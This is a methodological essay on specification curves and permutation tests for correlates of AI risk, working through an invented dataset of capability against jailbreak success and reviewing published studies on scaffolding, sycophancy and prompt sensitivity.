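The two judges agree about nine of the AI models, but judge 2 scores every model in family A 30 points lower than judge 1 does. Perhaps these models surround their answers with warnings, and judge 2 counts many such answers as refusals. The analyst doesn't yet know which judge is right.

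The other open choice is the sample, which can be all twelve AI models or only the most capable member of each family, since that is the one most people would consider. Two judges and two samples give four specifications.

### One correlation in full

The first specification uses judge 1 and all twelve AI models. The average capability is 55 and the average attack success rate is 40. The least capable model in family A contributes (35 − 55) × (56 − 40), or −320, to the sum of products. The products sum to −860 for family A, −185 for B, −335 for C and −410 for D, for a total of −1,790.

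The squared distances add up to 1,700 for capability and 4,178 for attack success, so the Pearson correlation is

r = −1,790 / √(1,700 × 4,178) = −0.67.

To get the ordinary p-value, the analyst converts the correlation to a t statistic:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = −0.672 × √10 / √(1 − 0.451) = −2.87.

With ten degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.017. A researcher who ran only this specification could report that capability significantly predicts resistance to jailbreaks. The regression slope is −1,790 / 1,700, so attack success falls by about one point for each extra point of capability.

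### The curve

The same calculation for the other three specifications completes the curve.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation of capability with attack success** | −0.79 | −0.67 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Ordinary p-value | 0.21 | 0.017 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Judge 1 | ● | ● | | |
| Judge 2 | | | ● | ● |
| All twelve AI models | | ● | | ● |
| Most capable of each family | ● | | ● | |

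All four correlations are negative, with a median of −0.49, and one is statistically significant. The strongest is not significant because it comes from only four AI models. With four points, the p-value of a Pearson correlation is 1 minus the correlation's absolute value, so a correlation weaker than ±0.95 cannot be significant at the 5% level.

Each judge's specifications fill one half of the curve. Switching from judge 1 to judge 2 changes the correlation by almost 0.5, while switching samples changes it by about 0.1. Without family A, the two judges' scores are identical and the correlation across the remaining nine AI models is −0.46 (p = 0.22).

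The judges therefore disagree only about family A, and a person could settle the disagreement by reading some of that family's answers. A random sample of 100 would give the share of harmful answers to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell a true rate of 60% from one of 30%. If judge 2 turned out to be wrong, the analyst should remove its two specifications instead of averaging over them.

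### Shuffling whole families

The p-value of 0.017 assumes that the twelve AI models are independent, but models in the same family share training data and methods. The alternative is to shuffle whole families. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes this type of permutation test for data in related groups.

Here, the analyst keeps each family's three attack success rates together and in order, and pairs them with the three capability scores of a randomly chosen family. For example, swapping the rates of families A and B pairs capability scores of 35, 40 and 45 with rates of 51, 55 and 59, which changes the correlation to −0.62. The analyst can run all 24 arrangements, including the real one.

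In the first specification, three of the 24 arrangements have a correlation of −0.67 or below, and five have one of +0.67 or above. Eight are at least as extreme as the real data, so the p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. More arrangements reach the positive extreme because the AI models within each family always keep their order and attack success rises with capability in every family, which adds the same positive amount to every arrangement's correlation. Doubling the count on the negative side instead would give a p-value of 6/24, or 0.25.

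The table gives the results for all four specifications, counting both directions.

| Specification | Correlation | Ordinary p-value | Arrangements at least as extreme | Family-level p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, all twelve | −0.67 | 0.017 | 8 of 24 | 0.33 |
| Judge 1, most capable | −0.79 | 0.21 | 6 of 24 | 0.25 |
| Judge 2, all twelve | −0.21 | 0.51 | 22 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Judge 2, most capable | −0.31 | 0.69 | 20 of 24 | 0.83 |

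The p-value changes far more for the first specification than for the second, because the ordinary calculation counts each family three times when it includes all twelve AI models. When the analyst keeps only one model per family, the calculation already uses four data points.

With only four families, even a perfect pattern would barely be statistically significant. *Multi-level block permutation*, a later paper on the same approach, describes some loss of statistical power as unavoidable when fewer rearrangements are possible. A few more families help a great deal. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) had seven, which allow 5,040 arrangements, and found a correlation of 0.89 between two family averages (p = 0.012). After adjustment for the models' initial accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.77 (p = 0.088).

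### The joint test

The joint test measures how often chance alone would produce a median at least as far from zero as −0.49. For each of the 24 arrangements, the analyst recalculates all four correlations and takes the absolute value of their median.

As in the hurricane study, every specification runs on the same shuffled data, so a shuffle that swaps the attack success rates of families A and B swaps them under both judges. The four correlations are then −0.62 and −0.73 with judge 1 and −0.57 and −0.70 with judge 2. Their median is −0.66, further from zero than the median in the unshuffled data.

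Ten of the 24 arrangements have a median at least as far from zero as the real arrangement's, so the joint p-value is 10/24, or 0.42. Capability and attack success could easily show this much association if the four families had been matched at random.

The other features of the curve are no more unusual. All four correlations have the same sign in 18 of the 24 arrangements, so their agreement is very weak evidence. At least one correlation is significant under an ordinary test in half of the arrangements, so a researcher who treated these AI models as independent and looked for any significant result would succeed half the time when the families were matched at random.

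A real analysis would often include control variables, which complicate the shuffling. Winkler and colleagues found that the Freedman–Lane procedure was one of the two most reliable methods they compared. To adjust for release date with this procedure, the analyst first predicts attack success from release date alone, then shuffles what the prediction leaves unexplained, adds the predictions back and reruns the full regression. The analyst can again shuffle whole families, but only if the families are equal in size and their members are in a consistent order, as in the invented data. Real families rarely meet these conditions, and averaging each family first is a simple way to avoid the problem.

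### Comparing siblings

Within every family, the more capable AI models are easier to jailbreak. In family D, capability rises from 65 to 75 while attack success rises from 26% to 34%, a slope of +0.8 points of attack success per point of capability. The other three families have the same slope, but the slope across all twelve AI models is −1.05.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation in a whole population has the opposite direction in each of its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*. People who answer test questions faster also tend to answer more accurately, yet each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Both relations are real because the first is between different people and the second is within the same person at different speeds.

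The overall slope in the invented data is a weighted average of two slopes. Across the four family averages, the slope is −1.3, and between siblings it is +0.8. The weights are the shares of the variation in capability that lie between and within families. Of the total of 1,700, 1,500 lies between families and 200 within them, so

(1,500/1,700) × (−1.3) + (200/1,700) × 0.8 = −1.05.

The overall slope mostly reflects differences between families, because models from the same family differ little in capability in this dataset. If each family had covered a wider range of capability, the same two relations could have produced a slope near zero, or even a positive one.

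Which slope matters depends on the decision. According to judge 1, someone choosing between the existing families would do better with C or D than with A or B. But suppose the developer of family D plans a new sibling with a capability of 80. The regression on all twelve AI models predicts an attack success rate of about 14%, while family D's own trend predicts 38%. Family D's trend is more relevant if the developer keeps the same methods, because the 14% forecast comes mainly from differences between developers.

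The sibling comparison therefore needs its own curve. Adding its slopes to the four from the first curve would give a median of −0.33, which is not an answer to either question. The new curve has two specifications, one for each judge, because a sample with one AI model per family contains no siblings to compare. Both slopes are +0.8. The judges' disagreement doesn't affect the slope, because judge 2 lowers the scores of all three members of family A equally.

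To test this curve, the analyst shuffles attack success rates within each family. Each family's three rates can be arranged in six ways, so the four families allow 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements. Only the real arrangement and its exact reverse are this extreme, which gives a p-value of 2/1,296, or 0.0015. This is strong evidence that the pattern is not a coincidence, provided models in the same family are interchangeable apart from their capability. Capability may still not be the cause, because the more capable models in each family might also have had less safety training.

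The relationship between size and safety is less consistent in real model families. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested AI models on newly generated harmful prompts and found that safety in the Gemma-3 family fell from 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version to 85.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version. On older, fixed tests, where nearly every AI model scores close to the maximum, the gap was only 1.1 points. *The Granularity Gap* found that Google's larger Gemini Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini Flash in generation 2.5 (average scores of 1.94 and 1.71) but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0 (1.46 and 1.53).

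Wang and colleagues correlated capability with misbehaviour and with jailbreak success within each of six developers that had at least four AI models in their study. The correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged +0.14 for misbehaviour and −0.26 for jailbreak success. A single within-family slope, like the one in the invented data, would hide these differences, so a real analysis should also report each family separately.

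### A fair verdict

The original result of −0.67 is a correct calculation from a defensible specification, and nothing in the curve suggests misconduct. But the p-value of 0.017 depends on treating siblings as independent and on accepting judge 1's scores for family A. A fair verdict would be:

Across these four families, more capable models tended to be harder to jailbreak. The size of this association depends heavily on how the judge scores one family, and an association this strong could easily arise by chance. Within each family, however, the more capable models were easier to jailbreak.

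The original claim passes a rule that every estimate must have the same sign, but fails one that requires a family-level joint p-value below 0.05. The second rule is better here because three-quarters of the shuffled arrangements would pass the first.

The verdict should not be that capability and attack success are unrelated across families, because four families are too few to rule out even a strong relation. Knowing which judge is right about family A would not change that. Judge 1's family-level p-values are 0.33 and 0.25, and judge 2's are higher.

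Wang and colleagues saw something similar in real data. Across their first seven AI models, scores on two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

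### What to demand of a real analysis

Readers can't judge a specification curve from the figure alone. They should look for the following:

- **The question.** The report should state whether it compares AI models in general, families or siblings, and should not combine them in one curve.
- **Every choice and option, including those the analyst rejected.** Short, Inceler and colleagues (2025), in *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses*, present free software that records these decisions and the reasons for them. With such a record, a reader who misses an option can check whether the analysts rejected it or never thought of it.
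- **Excluded combinations.** Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, point out that two options can each be defensible but produce unstable results together. They advise analysts to explain every combination they remove, and to preregister the list.
- **Excluded AI models.** The report should name each one and the rule that removed it. It should also say whether the analyst chose the rule before seeing the attack success rates.
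- **The unit of resampling.** For each p-value and interval, the report should say whether the analyst shuffled or redrew AI models, families or developers, and how many there were. It should also give the result without each family. In Wang and colleagues' data, removing one developer at a time moved the correlation of +0.02 to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.
- **All the estimates.** A median and a count of significant results are useful summaries, but readers also need the full curve. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) prints the results of all 960 of its specifications in an appendix, with separate figures for each algorithm and type of regression.
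- **Data and code.** The minimum is a table with each AI model's exact version, family, trait and risk scores, together with the code that produces the curve. To try another judge, readers also need the AI models' answers. Wang and colleagues released logs and scripts that reproduce their analysis without any new queries. They warn that collecting the answers again may give different results, because outsiders can't fully control which version of an AI model a provider runs.

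## What specification curves on AI systems have found

Nobody seems to have published a specification curve that tests a correlate of risk across AI models. A general search in late 2026 found none, though it did not include separate searches for jailbreaking, sycophancy and misbehaviour. The published curves on AI systems test other claims, such as whether the software around an AI model changes its safety scores. They show which choices matter when researchers measure how AI models behave, and which errors a curve can miss.

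### Six AI models in four set-ups

The most detailed example concerns scaffolds, which are programs that organise an AI model's work, for instance by dividing a task into steps. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared three scaffolds with asking the AI model directly:

- With ReAct, the AI model alternates between reasoning and using three simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
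- With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the AI model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- With map-reduce, the AI model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the same AI model, called workers, answer these, and a final call combines the results.

Six leading AI models of February 2026, each from a different developer, answered up to 2,617 test items in all four ways. After some exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 answers. The items come from four benchmarks. The questions in BBQ invite a stereotype, and those in TruthfulQA are about common misconceptions. The third benchmark combines requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. Some are harmful and others only look harmful, and the AI model should refuse only the harmful ones. The fourth measures sycophancy with opinion questions from the Perez test.

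The table gives the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, compared with asking directly.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The same AI models answered the same items with and without each scaffold, so these differences show the causal effect of the scaffold and its prompts. Comparisons between different AI models cannot show the effect of capability or size as directly. But a scaffold is something a developer adds, not a trait of the AI model, so the study does not test a correlate of risk.

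### The two curves

Each specification is a logistic regression that adjusts for the AI model and the benchmark. It measures effects as changes in the odds, the number of safe answers for each unsafe one. When asked directly, the AI models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time, which is odds of about 3.1. An odds ratio of 0.62 would lower the odds to about 2.

The main curve covers three analytic choices, which give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications.

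| Analytic choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | all four; without sycophancy; without XSTest and OR-Bench |
| AI models | all six; without Claude Opus 4.6; without DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Unreadable answers | count as unsafe; leave out |

Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 specifications, and every result was statistically significant. The median odds ratio was 0.62, and the estimates ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15 specifications and ReAct in 12.

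The last two counts are easy to misread, because with 60,112 answers even a tiny effect can be significant. In the main analysis, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 points. Gringras had preregistered changes of less than 2 points as negligible, and both effects passed a formal test against that threshold. At least two of the 12 significant results for ReAct are also improvements, probably from specifications that leave out the combined XSTest and OR-Bench benchmark, the only one on which ReAct clearly lowered scores.

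A second, exploratory curve covers nine choices and five AI models, giving 384 specifications. Map-reduce appears in 256 of them. Its odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those and significantly below 1 in 233 (91%). The median odds ratio was 0.76, a milder effect than in the main curve. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the specifications, although it had slightly reduced safety in the main analysis.

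Neither curve has a joint test. Gringras planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 permutations, but ran the two smaller sets of specifications without permutations. For map-reduce, a joint test that shuffled set-ups within test items would almost certainly be significant, because the main regression gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁶. For the other two scaffolds, the curves provide only counts of significant results, which Gringras warns are no substitute for a test of the curve.

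Those counts also changed when Gringras clustered the standard errors by test item. The first plot of the main curve had treated all answers as unrelated, even though the same items appear in every set-up. Clustering by family usually makes a correlation between AI models less certain, but clustering by item made these estimates more certain. A hard item tends to be hard with and without a scaffold, so the difference between the two scores varies less than it would for unrelated items. The estimates themselves stayed the same, but 13 more became significant, all for ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, raising the count for those two together from 14 of 36 to 27 of 36.

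### Choices that the main curve left out

The unanimous result for map-reduce is partly due to the choice of specifications. All 18 include BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce lowered scores. Where specifications omit benchmarks, they omit only sycophancy, where map-reduce made almost no difference, or XSTest and OR-Bench, where it helped.

An analyst could defend leaving out TruthfulQA, because Gringras included it as a control on which scaffolds should have no effect. A rough calculation from the results for each benchmark suggests that leaving it out would shrink the overall loss from 7.3 points to less than 2, which is within the range Gringras defined as negligible. The choice of AI models is a more demanding test, because Opus and DeepSeek lost the most under map-reduce. The result holds without either of them.

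The main curve covers three of the 29 analytic choices in Gringras's plan and none of the six that concern scoring. An earlier version of the study used keywords to detect refusals, and Gringras later compared these scores with an AI judge's on five exploratory findings. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, it flagged 39.3% of certain map-reduce sub-answers as leaking information, compared with 4.4% for the AI judge. DeepSeek's score on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under keyword scoring but rose by 3.6 points under the AI judge.

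The keyword scores and the AI judge had a kappa of only 0.35 across 11,622 answers, while two AI judges had a kappa of 0.86 on a smaller sample. The low agreement is a strong reason to keep keyword scoring out of a curve, as with the keyword matching in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. It casts less doubt on the result for map-reduce, because only XSTest and OR-Bench needed a judge, and they supplied 19.3% of the answers. The rest were multiple-choice, and a program read the letter of each answer.

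Even extracting a multiple-choice answer from an AI model's response requires choosing a rule. Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before giving its final answer. Taking the last valid answer instead of the first raised its accuracy on one version of BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other AI models' accuracy hardly changed. In a table of six AI models, a 16-point change in one model's score could easily create or remove a correlation with capability.

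Gringras also found a scoring error that no specification would have revealed, because every specification would have contained it. In a side test of commercial agent software, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter and sometimes mistook the word "I", as in "I can determine that", for an answer. Fixing the program reduced the gap between two products from 48 percentage points to 15. The main study used a different program that accepted only valid letters. Gringras found the error by reading the answers alongside their scores, which is worth doing before running any curve.

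The specifications also share their prompts, which seem to explain much of the harm from map-reduce. Splitting a multiple-choice question into sub-questions usually removes the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the process and found signs of the options in half of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most 4% of the inputs to any worker. Giving the options back to the workers on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four AI models, but none of it for Llama 4.

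Map-reduce does lower scores on these benchmarks, as the curve indicates, but partly because the workers no longer see the same question. The effect might be much smaller on tasks without answer options.

### The format of the answer

That discovery led Gringras to compare answer formats directly. Five of the AI models answered 220 items twice, once with options to choose from and once in their own words. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers.

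| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

An AI judge scored the free answers, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. A judge that was lenient on every benchmark would have raised all five scores, but not all of them rose. However, each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient on some.

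Changing the format also changed the order of the AI models on sycophancy.

| AI model | Non-sycophantic, multiple choice | Non-sycophantic, own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 is the least sycophantic model with options, and Opus is the least sycophantic without them. The two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.71. By the formula for two risk measures given earlier, a trait with a correlation of 0.5 with one column could have any correlation from −0.25 to 0.96 with the other. Five AI models are too few to estimate the correlation between the columns well, but the result suggests drawing a separate curve for each format, at least for sycophancy. It may also help explain why studies of sycophancy and size disagree, since they use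 both formats.

### Test items or AI models?

Gringras estimates the overall effect of map-reduce at −7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −8.1 to −6.4. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the test items while keeping the same six AI models. It therefore reflects how much the result might change with other items of the same kind, but not with other AI models, and the six differ a great deal.

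| AI model | Safe answers when asked directly | Change under map-reduce, all benchmarks | Change under map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Treating the six overall changes as a sample from AI models in general gives an average change of −7.0 points, with a 95% interval of −14.6 to +0.6. A permutation test gives a similar result, with a p-value of 0.125. If map-reduce had no effect on average and each AI model's score was equally likely to rise or fall, all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely, and eight of them have an average at least as far from zero as the real one. The evidence that map-reduce lowered the average score of these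 six AI models is very strong, but the evidence that it would do so for AI models in general is modest.

In the last column, which covers sycophancy items, map-reduce reduced Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% but raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across the five AI models with data barely changed, so an evaluator who knew only that average could not predict how map-reduce would affect a particular AI model.

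For a correlation with capability, the 60,112 answers would supply only six data points, one for each AI model.

### A correlation across five AI models

Gringras reports one correlation in which each data point is an AI model. When a model splits up a sycophancy question under map-reduce, the sub-questions it gives to workers sometimes mention the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Gringras suspected that these mentions carry the pressure to agree into the workers' answers, and compared how often each model included them with how much more sycophantic it became under map-reduce.

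| AI model | Questions with such a mention | Rise in sycophancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.0% | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | +16.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 29.8% | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 25.8% | −18.8 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.90, and Gringras gives a p-value of 0.037, using an approximation that works poorly with so few rows. Of the 120 possible orders of five AI models, one matches perfectly, for a correlation of 1, and four others swap just one pair of neighbours, for a correlation of 0.90. Five more orders are equally extreme in the negative direction. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is not significant. The Pearson correlation is 0.74, with an ordinary p-value of about 0.15.

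Gringras calls the analysis exploratory and does not claim that the mentions cause sycophancy. The idea is plausible, and the same study has further evidence for it. Under map-reduce, answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned such a feature and 60.3% when they did not. But AI models may mention the user's politics mostly on questions where politics matters more, so this comparison doesn't settle the cause either.

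The study also correlates an AI model's score when asked directly with the change in its score under map-reduce, across the 23 available combinations of AI model and benchmark. Higher direct scores tended to fall more (correlation −0.41, p = 0.0495). Gringras notes that the direct score enters both quantities, because the change is the map-reduce score minus the direct score. An AI model that does well by luck when asked directly will therefore seem to lose more under map-reduce. The 23 combinations also come from only six AI models, so the p-value is probably too small.

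### What changed between February and October

A blog post from February 2026, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, presented an earlier analysis of the same experiment. Several results had changed by October.

| | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the main analysis | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Overall effect of map-reduce | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Non-sycophantic answers when asked directly | 29.2% | 33.8% |
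| Effect of answer format on BBQ | +16.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Reliability of an overall safety score | 0.000 | 0.251 |
| Findings that keyword scoring would have distorted | five | four of five |
| Status of the format experiment | confirmatory | exploratory |

The sycophancy result changed because all 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February, those answers made Gemini 3 Pro look like the most sycophantic of the six models, with only 6.0% of them non-sycophantic. Gringras later discovered this and removed the answers. A specification that left out Gemini would have shown that the average depended on it, but not why.

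The effect of format on BBQ shrank because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, while the score for free answers stayed at 99.2%. The February post had used the original 16-point gap as its main illustration. The corrected gap is about 5 points.

The reliability figure, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well AI models would keep their relative positions on an average safety score if researchers used other benchmarks and scaffolds. The February post concluded from a value of 0.000 that separate scores for each benchmark were "a mathematical necessity". The October version is more careful because its estimate of 0.251 has a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

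The October version also reports a reliability of 0.00 with the answers that Gringras later excluded, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing data, and 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. The intervals for these estimates all run from 0 to at least 0.75. The number of AI models again limits the analysis, because the main estimate uses only five.

If the true reliability is near 0.25, a true correlation of 0.6 between capability and an average safety score would appear as about 0.3, which is another reason to draw a separate curve for each benchmark.

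The main result for map-reduce did not change, which is reassuring. But most of the other changes came from corrections to the data or the scoring. The main curve did not vary the scoring, and the only rule it varied for excluding individual answers was the one for unreadable answers.

### Curves over prompts

Other researchers have used specification curves to study how the wording and settings of an experiment affect its results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examines anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number just mentioned. Its 2,430 specifications combine different AI model families, system prompts, question topics, distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, ways of presenting the anchor, and rules for outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could report human-like anchoring,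 no anchoring, or the reverse of anchoring, depending on the specification.

Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between conditions. An absurdly distant anchor may well have a different effect from a plausible one, and in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms the two are not equivalent. Vaccaro's warning about generalization is harder to dismiss, because a researcher could pick three AI models from different families that all show anchoring and present them as a robustness check, even though most other combinations would have shown something else. The same could happen with a correlate of risk if researchers test many families and report only the ones that agree.

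In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh had six AI models play respondents in an American election survey. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of examples in the prompt. The full grid has 2,592 cells, and the analysis covers 600 specifications on three survey questions.

The expected difference between supporters of the two parties appeared in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and in 83% for the third. A permutation test put the threshold for chance at about 49%, so the direction of the difference is well supported. Its size is not well supported, because on the well-posed questions the simulated gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real respondents. An effect can therefore have the same sign in nearly every specification even when the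 estimate of its size is badly wrong.

The most influential choice depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16.0% of the variance in the answers and the AI model explained 6.5%. On the other two topics, the AI model mattered most. Researchers who study correlates with a single wording could mistake a reaction to that wording for a stable difference between AI models.

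### Curves over design and measurement

Researchers have also used specification curves to study fairness, meaning whether an automated system treats groups of people equally. According to Gringras, *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) varied the design decisions behind a machine learning system and found that these substantially changed its measured fairness. The paper's title refers to "fairness hacking", or choosing an analysis because it makes a system look fair. A developer could similarly choose an analysis because it gives a better safety score.

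Other researchers use AI systems as tools. AI agents have run specification curves for published papers, as in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), and AI models often classify texts that researchers then analyse. Birkenmaier and Lechner, for example, used an AI model to find signs of warmth and concern for others in statements by German politicians, and concluded that such language is more common among politicians from left-leaning parties. *Making Uncertainty Visible* reran their study.

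The new analysis has 960 specifications. A prompted AI model classifies the sentences in 288 of them, and an older type of classifier or a smaller, specially trained language model classifies them in the other 672. The researchers also varied the training data, the sample of sentences and the regression. They drew separate curves for the two types of regression because one compares party averages and the other uses individual sentences.

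Most estimates were in the same direction as the original finding. The choice of classifier affected their size, and the AI models Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave consistently lower estimates than the other classifiers. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of sentences from each party, most confidence intervals included zero. The researchers left out DeepSeek-V3, the AI model Birkenmaier and Lechner had chosen, because they could not run it themselves and considered results from such models impossible to reproduce.

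Deciding which classifiers to include was difficult. Birkenmaier and Lechner had picked DeepSeek-V3 because it was the most accurate on a test set. The researchers kept the less accurate alternatives, arguing that overall accuracy does not show whether a classifier makes more mistakes on some parties than on others, and that such uneven mistakes can bias the regression. Choosing which jailbreak judges to include poses the same difficulty.

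Some classifiers also failed to return a usable answer. One AI model, Teuken, failed on more than half of the sentences in every specification, and a specially trained language model failed completely in 36 cases. Failures were more common for some parties than for others, so leaving out the failures could distort the comparison. If a judge fails more often on some AI models' answers than on others', a study of correlates has the same problem, and its curve should show each model's failure rate beside the estimates.

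## Pooling published studies and counting the correlates that survive

One specification curve tests one claim, so finding out how many of the reported correlates are robust requires extending the method to a whole literature. An analyst can do this in two ways. The first is to obtain the data behind each study, run a separate curve on each dataset, and count the claims that meet a stated criterion. The second is to combine the published results in a meta-analysis, which averages the effects from several studies, and draw a single curve over the many defensible ways of averaging.

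A separate specification curve for each published claim shows how much that claim depends on the choices made in its analysis, but drawing one requires the study's data. A specification curve over meta-analyses requires only an effect size and a sample size from each study, and it shows how much the overall average depends on which studies the analyst includes.

### Which studies to pool, and how

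A meta-analysis of correlations usually converts each correlation r to Fisher's z,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a variance of about 1/(n − 3) when the n AI models are independent. The analyst averages the z values, weighting each by n − 3, and converts the average back to a correlation. For example, the two public prompt-injection competitions found correlations of about −0.31 between capability and attack success, in 19 and 13 AI models. The weights are 16 and 10, the pooled correlation is again −0.31, and its 95% interval runs from −0.61 to +0.06. Pooling makes the interval narrower than in either study, but only by assuming that all 32 rows are independent.

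Voracek, Kossmeier and Tran (2019), in *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?*, drew a specification curve over pooled averages. Their example is the ratio of the index finger's length to the ring finger's, which some researchers treat as a sign of exposure to testosterone before birth. A 2003 study of 50 men found that the right hand's ratio correlated with a variation in the androgen receptor gene (r = 0.29). Voracek and colleagues collected 31 samples totaling 10,183 people.

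They call the choices about which studies to pool "Which" factors and the choices about how to pool them "How" factors. The six Which factors are the participants' sex, age group, health and ethnicity, how their fingers were measured, and whether a full publication gave an exact effect size. For each factor, the analyst can include one group, the other, or both, which gives 3⁶ = 729 selections. Most contained fewer than two samples or repeated another selection, leaving 85 for the right hand, 62 for the left, and 52 for the difference between the hands.

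The How factors are the effect size (r or z) and four ways of weighting the studies. The fixed-effect method assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, while two random-effects methods allow the true effect to vary between studies. The fourth method weights every study equally, regardless of size. Combining the two effect sizes with the four weighting methods gives eight ways to pool each selection, for a total of 8 × (85 + 62 + 52) = 1,592 specifications.

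For the right hand, only 56 of the 680 averages were positive and significant. Many of these came from small selections of studies, weighted equally. Voracek and colleagues compare this to an informal literature review, where an author sees a few studies and treats them as equally informative.

For the joint test, they replaced each sample's correlation with a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and that sample's standard error, then recalculated the whole curve. They did this 1,000 times. At every position, the real curve lay within the middle 95% of the simulated curves. Because they checked each position separately, a curve with no real effect would leave this band somewhere more than 5% of the time, so a single crossing would have been weak evidence of an effect.

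For a claim about jailbreaks, the Which factors could include whether the AI models are open or closed, and whether a correlation is printed in the paper or read off a chart by the analyst. Tests that measure different kinds of risk still need separate curves.

### What breaks with AI safety papers

**Overlapping AI models.** The finger studies mostly tested different people. Voracek and colleagues found one paper that reused half the data from an earlier one, and left it out. AI safety papers, by contrast, test the same AI models again and again. Suppose two studies test n₁ and n₂ AI models and have m in common, and their risk scores have a correlation of ρ across AI models. If the trait has no effect, the correlations that the two studies report will themselves be correlated at about

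ρm / √(n₁n₂).

If two studies of 20 AI models share 15 of them and ρ = 0.8, their estimates have a correlation of 0.6. Ten such studies provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6)). An ordinary meta-analysis of them would give a standard error 2.5 times too small.

Methods for related effect sizes help only partly. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* pools trials in six ways, two of which, a three-level method and robust variance estimation, allow for several related results from the same study. But different studies are also related when they test the same AI models, so grouping results by study misses much of the overlap. It is better to put every AI model's score from every study in one table and resample whole model families. If two publications describe the same experiment, as AISI's trends report and the paper on the contest AISI sponsored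 do, the analyst should keep only one.

Studies report their results on different scales, some of which are easy to convert. If both variables are roughly normal, a Spearman correlation ρₛ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 2 sin(πρₛ/6), so −0.64 becomes −0.66. An R² gives the size of a correlation but not its sign. A comparison of one AI model with and without reasoning can't be converted to a correlation, so it needs its own analysis.

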